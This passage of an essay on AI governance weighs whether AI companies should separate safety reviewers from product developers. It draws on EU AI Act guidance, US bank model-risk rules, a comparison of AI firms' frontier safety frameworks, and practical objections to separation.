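But the code leaves companies several ways to avoid separating the roles. Separating them is one accepted way to satisfy the measure, so a company may argue that a different structure also satisfies it. The code is also voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since August 2026, so a company that rejects the code still needs a convincing alternative.

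### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long checked the mathematical models their own staff build, such as those used to decide who gets a loan. US regulators call the standard for doing this well "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026 with two other agencies, defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who can get changes made at any stage of a model's life. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to make others act on their findings.

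This definition handles the trade-off between knowledge and independence well, because it rules out both an outsider who does not understand the model and an expert whom everyone ignores. It also demands more than a ban on conflicting duties. A data protection officer can be fully independent under Article 38 and still lack the influence needed for effective challenge.

The regulators have softened the standard, though. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew the guidance in place since 2011. The older version put more weight on structure, stating that challengers have stronger incentives when they are more separate from the developers and when the bank's pay practices support them. The new version still warns of misaligned incentives between developers and validators, but it ties the quality of a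 review to its rigour and effectiveness rather than to the organisation chart. It also accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before anyone has validated it, with extra controls.

The regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks.

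In November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help its examiners assess these systems, which it calls "super intelligence." One of the framework's 16 components is internal audit and independent challenge, and the agency suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. But according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standards, and banks may adapt how independent their checks are to each use.

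The OCC also has a mild conflict of role. Citing an executive order, it states in the framework that it "supports the reasonable adoption of SI" by the banks it supervises. An examiner might therefore hesitate to press a bank to slow down. There is no evidence yet that any examiner has hesitated, but the framework is only a month old.

### What AI companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the published safety policies of 12 AI companies, each against the same 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each score comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement, so readers who disagree can see where.

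Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies scored especially poorly on independent oversight. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven of the 12 companies scored 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal audit.

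Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion. It would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap of the four areas. Much of what they want is therefore already in some company's policy. Appointing an auditor also requires no scientific breakthrough, unlike predicting what a new model might do.

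The scores are based on what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. A company could have a strong risk officer whom its policy never mentions, or describe an impressive post and ignore whoever holds it. Anthropic scored 75%, for example, although both publicly named holders of its post also had senior technical jobs. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. The benchmark was also partly their own, since Siméon Campos worked on both the comparison and the earlier proposal that supplied its criteria. Companies have revised their policies since then, so the individual scores may be out of date.

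Written promises have some legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised in its framework that its safety officer would have no product duties, the state might be able to enforce that promise. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to keep the promise vague.

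### The case against separation

Separating the roles can exclude the people who know a system best. If the rules bar everyone who worked on the system from reviewing it, the remaining reviewers may miss faults that an insider would find quickly.

A company can avoid much of this loss by letting insiders supply the analysis while someone else makes the decision. Insiders also have blind spots. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that internal testers, who are mostly adult technical professionals, look for the failures they can imagine, and may not foresee how a child would understand a chatbot's answer. The paper argues from past incidents and does not measure how many faults internal and external teams find, but it gives good reason not to treat familiarity with a model as the only useful expertise.

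Lending engineers to the safety team for a year or two would also bring in knowledge, but an engineer who expects to return to the product team has a reason not to annoy its manager. A permanent move would be safer, but the product team would lose an engineer.

A separate safety team may also become isolated. Developers could stop inviting its members to meetings, tell them about problems late, or treat them as an obstacle to get past in the final week. Something similar happened at Boeing, where the reforms made some employees reluctant to talk to representatives about compliance.

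A safety reviewer can, however, work alongside the developers every day while a separate manager decides the reviewer's pay and promotion. This would reduce the risk that the reviewer is cut off from the work, which the GDPR addresses by requiring organisations to involve the data protection officer early. But sitting together would probably bring back some of the social pressure that separation is meant to remove. There seems to be no direct comparison of integrated and separate safety teams to show whether isolation or social pressure is the greater risk.

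Reviewers with no stake in a product may also be too cautious. They take the blame if an approved system causes a disaster, while other people lose out when a good one is delayed. In the earlier invented example, an overseer who considered missed dangers and needless stops equally bad caught 84% of dangers and stopped needlessly in 16% of normal moments. An overseer who considered needless stops only about a third as bad as missed dangers would do best to lower the criterion from 1.0 to 0.5, which would catch 93% of dangers but cause needless stops in 31% of normal moments.

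That might be a good trade for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a bad one for a tool that finds tumours. A decision-maker should therefore also hear the case for release from people whose job is to make it. This is easier to arrange when the promoter and the overseer are different people, because each can argue openly for one side.

Small organisations have a more practical objection. A company with five employees can't have one of them work only on safety, and a town with one shuttle may not be able to afford a second attendant. Regulators partly accept this. The banking guidance is aimed mainly at large banks, and the EU's code has simpler arrangements for smaller companies. But being fairly small does not always excuse a conflict. Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO* reports that a diagnostic laboratory with about 200 employees was fined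 5,000 euros because its managing director was also its data protection officer.

Small organisations can share an overseer or hire one from outside instead. The GDPR allows an outside contractor to serve as data protection officer, and the X-FAB group had one officer serve several companies. For banks with few staff, Ankura's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* suggests more deliberate use of outside validators or a clearer separation of duties. An outsider who depends on one client for most of their income is hardly independent, so it would work better for many small companies to share a pool of reviewers than for each to contract its own. Two engineers could also review each other's systems at no extra cost, but each might go easy on the other in the hope of getting the same treatment.

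The hardest objection to answer is that an organisation can create independence on paper and change very little. It can give the safety officer a new title and a direct line to the chief executive, while the chief executive still wants the launch and sets the officer's pay. This may be worse than an open conflict, because regulators and customers who believe someone independent is watching may check less themselves.

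Boeing's experience supports this worry, since some of its representatives still answered to their old supervisors three years after the reorganisation. It is also a reason to check what happens to overseers, as well as where they appear on the organisation chart. An auditor could pick ten people who had objected to a release and ten colleagues in similar posts who had not, and compare their pay, duties and job titles two years later. Groups of ten are too small to detect a subtle effect, but if most of the objectors had lost their posts and none of the others had, the official reporting line would offer little reassurance.
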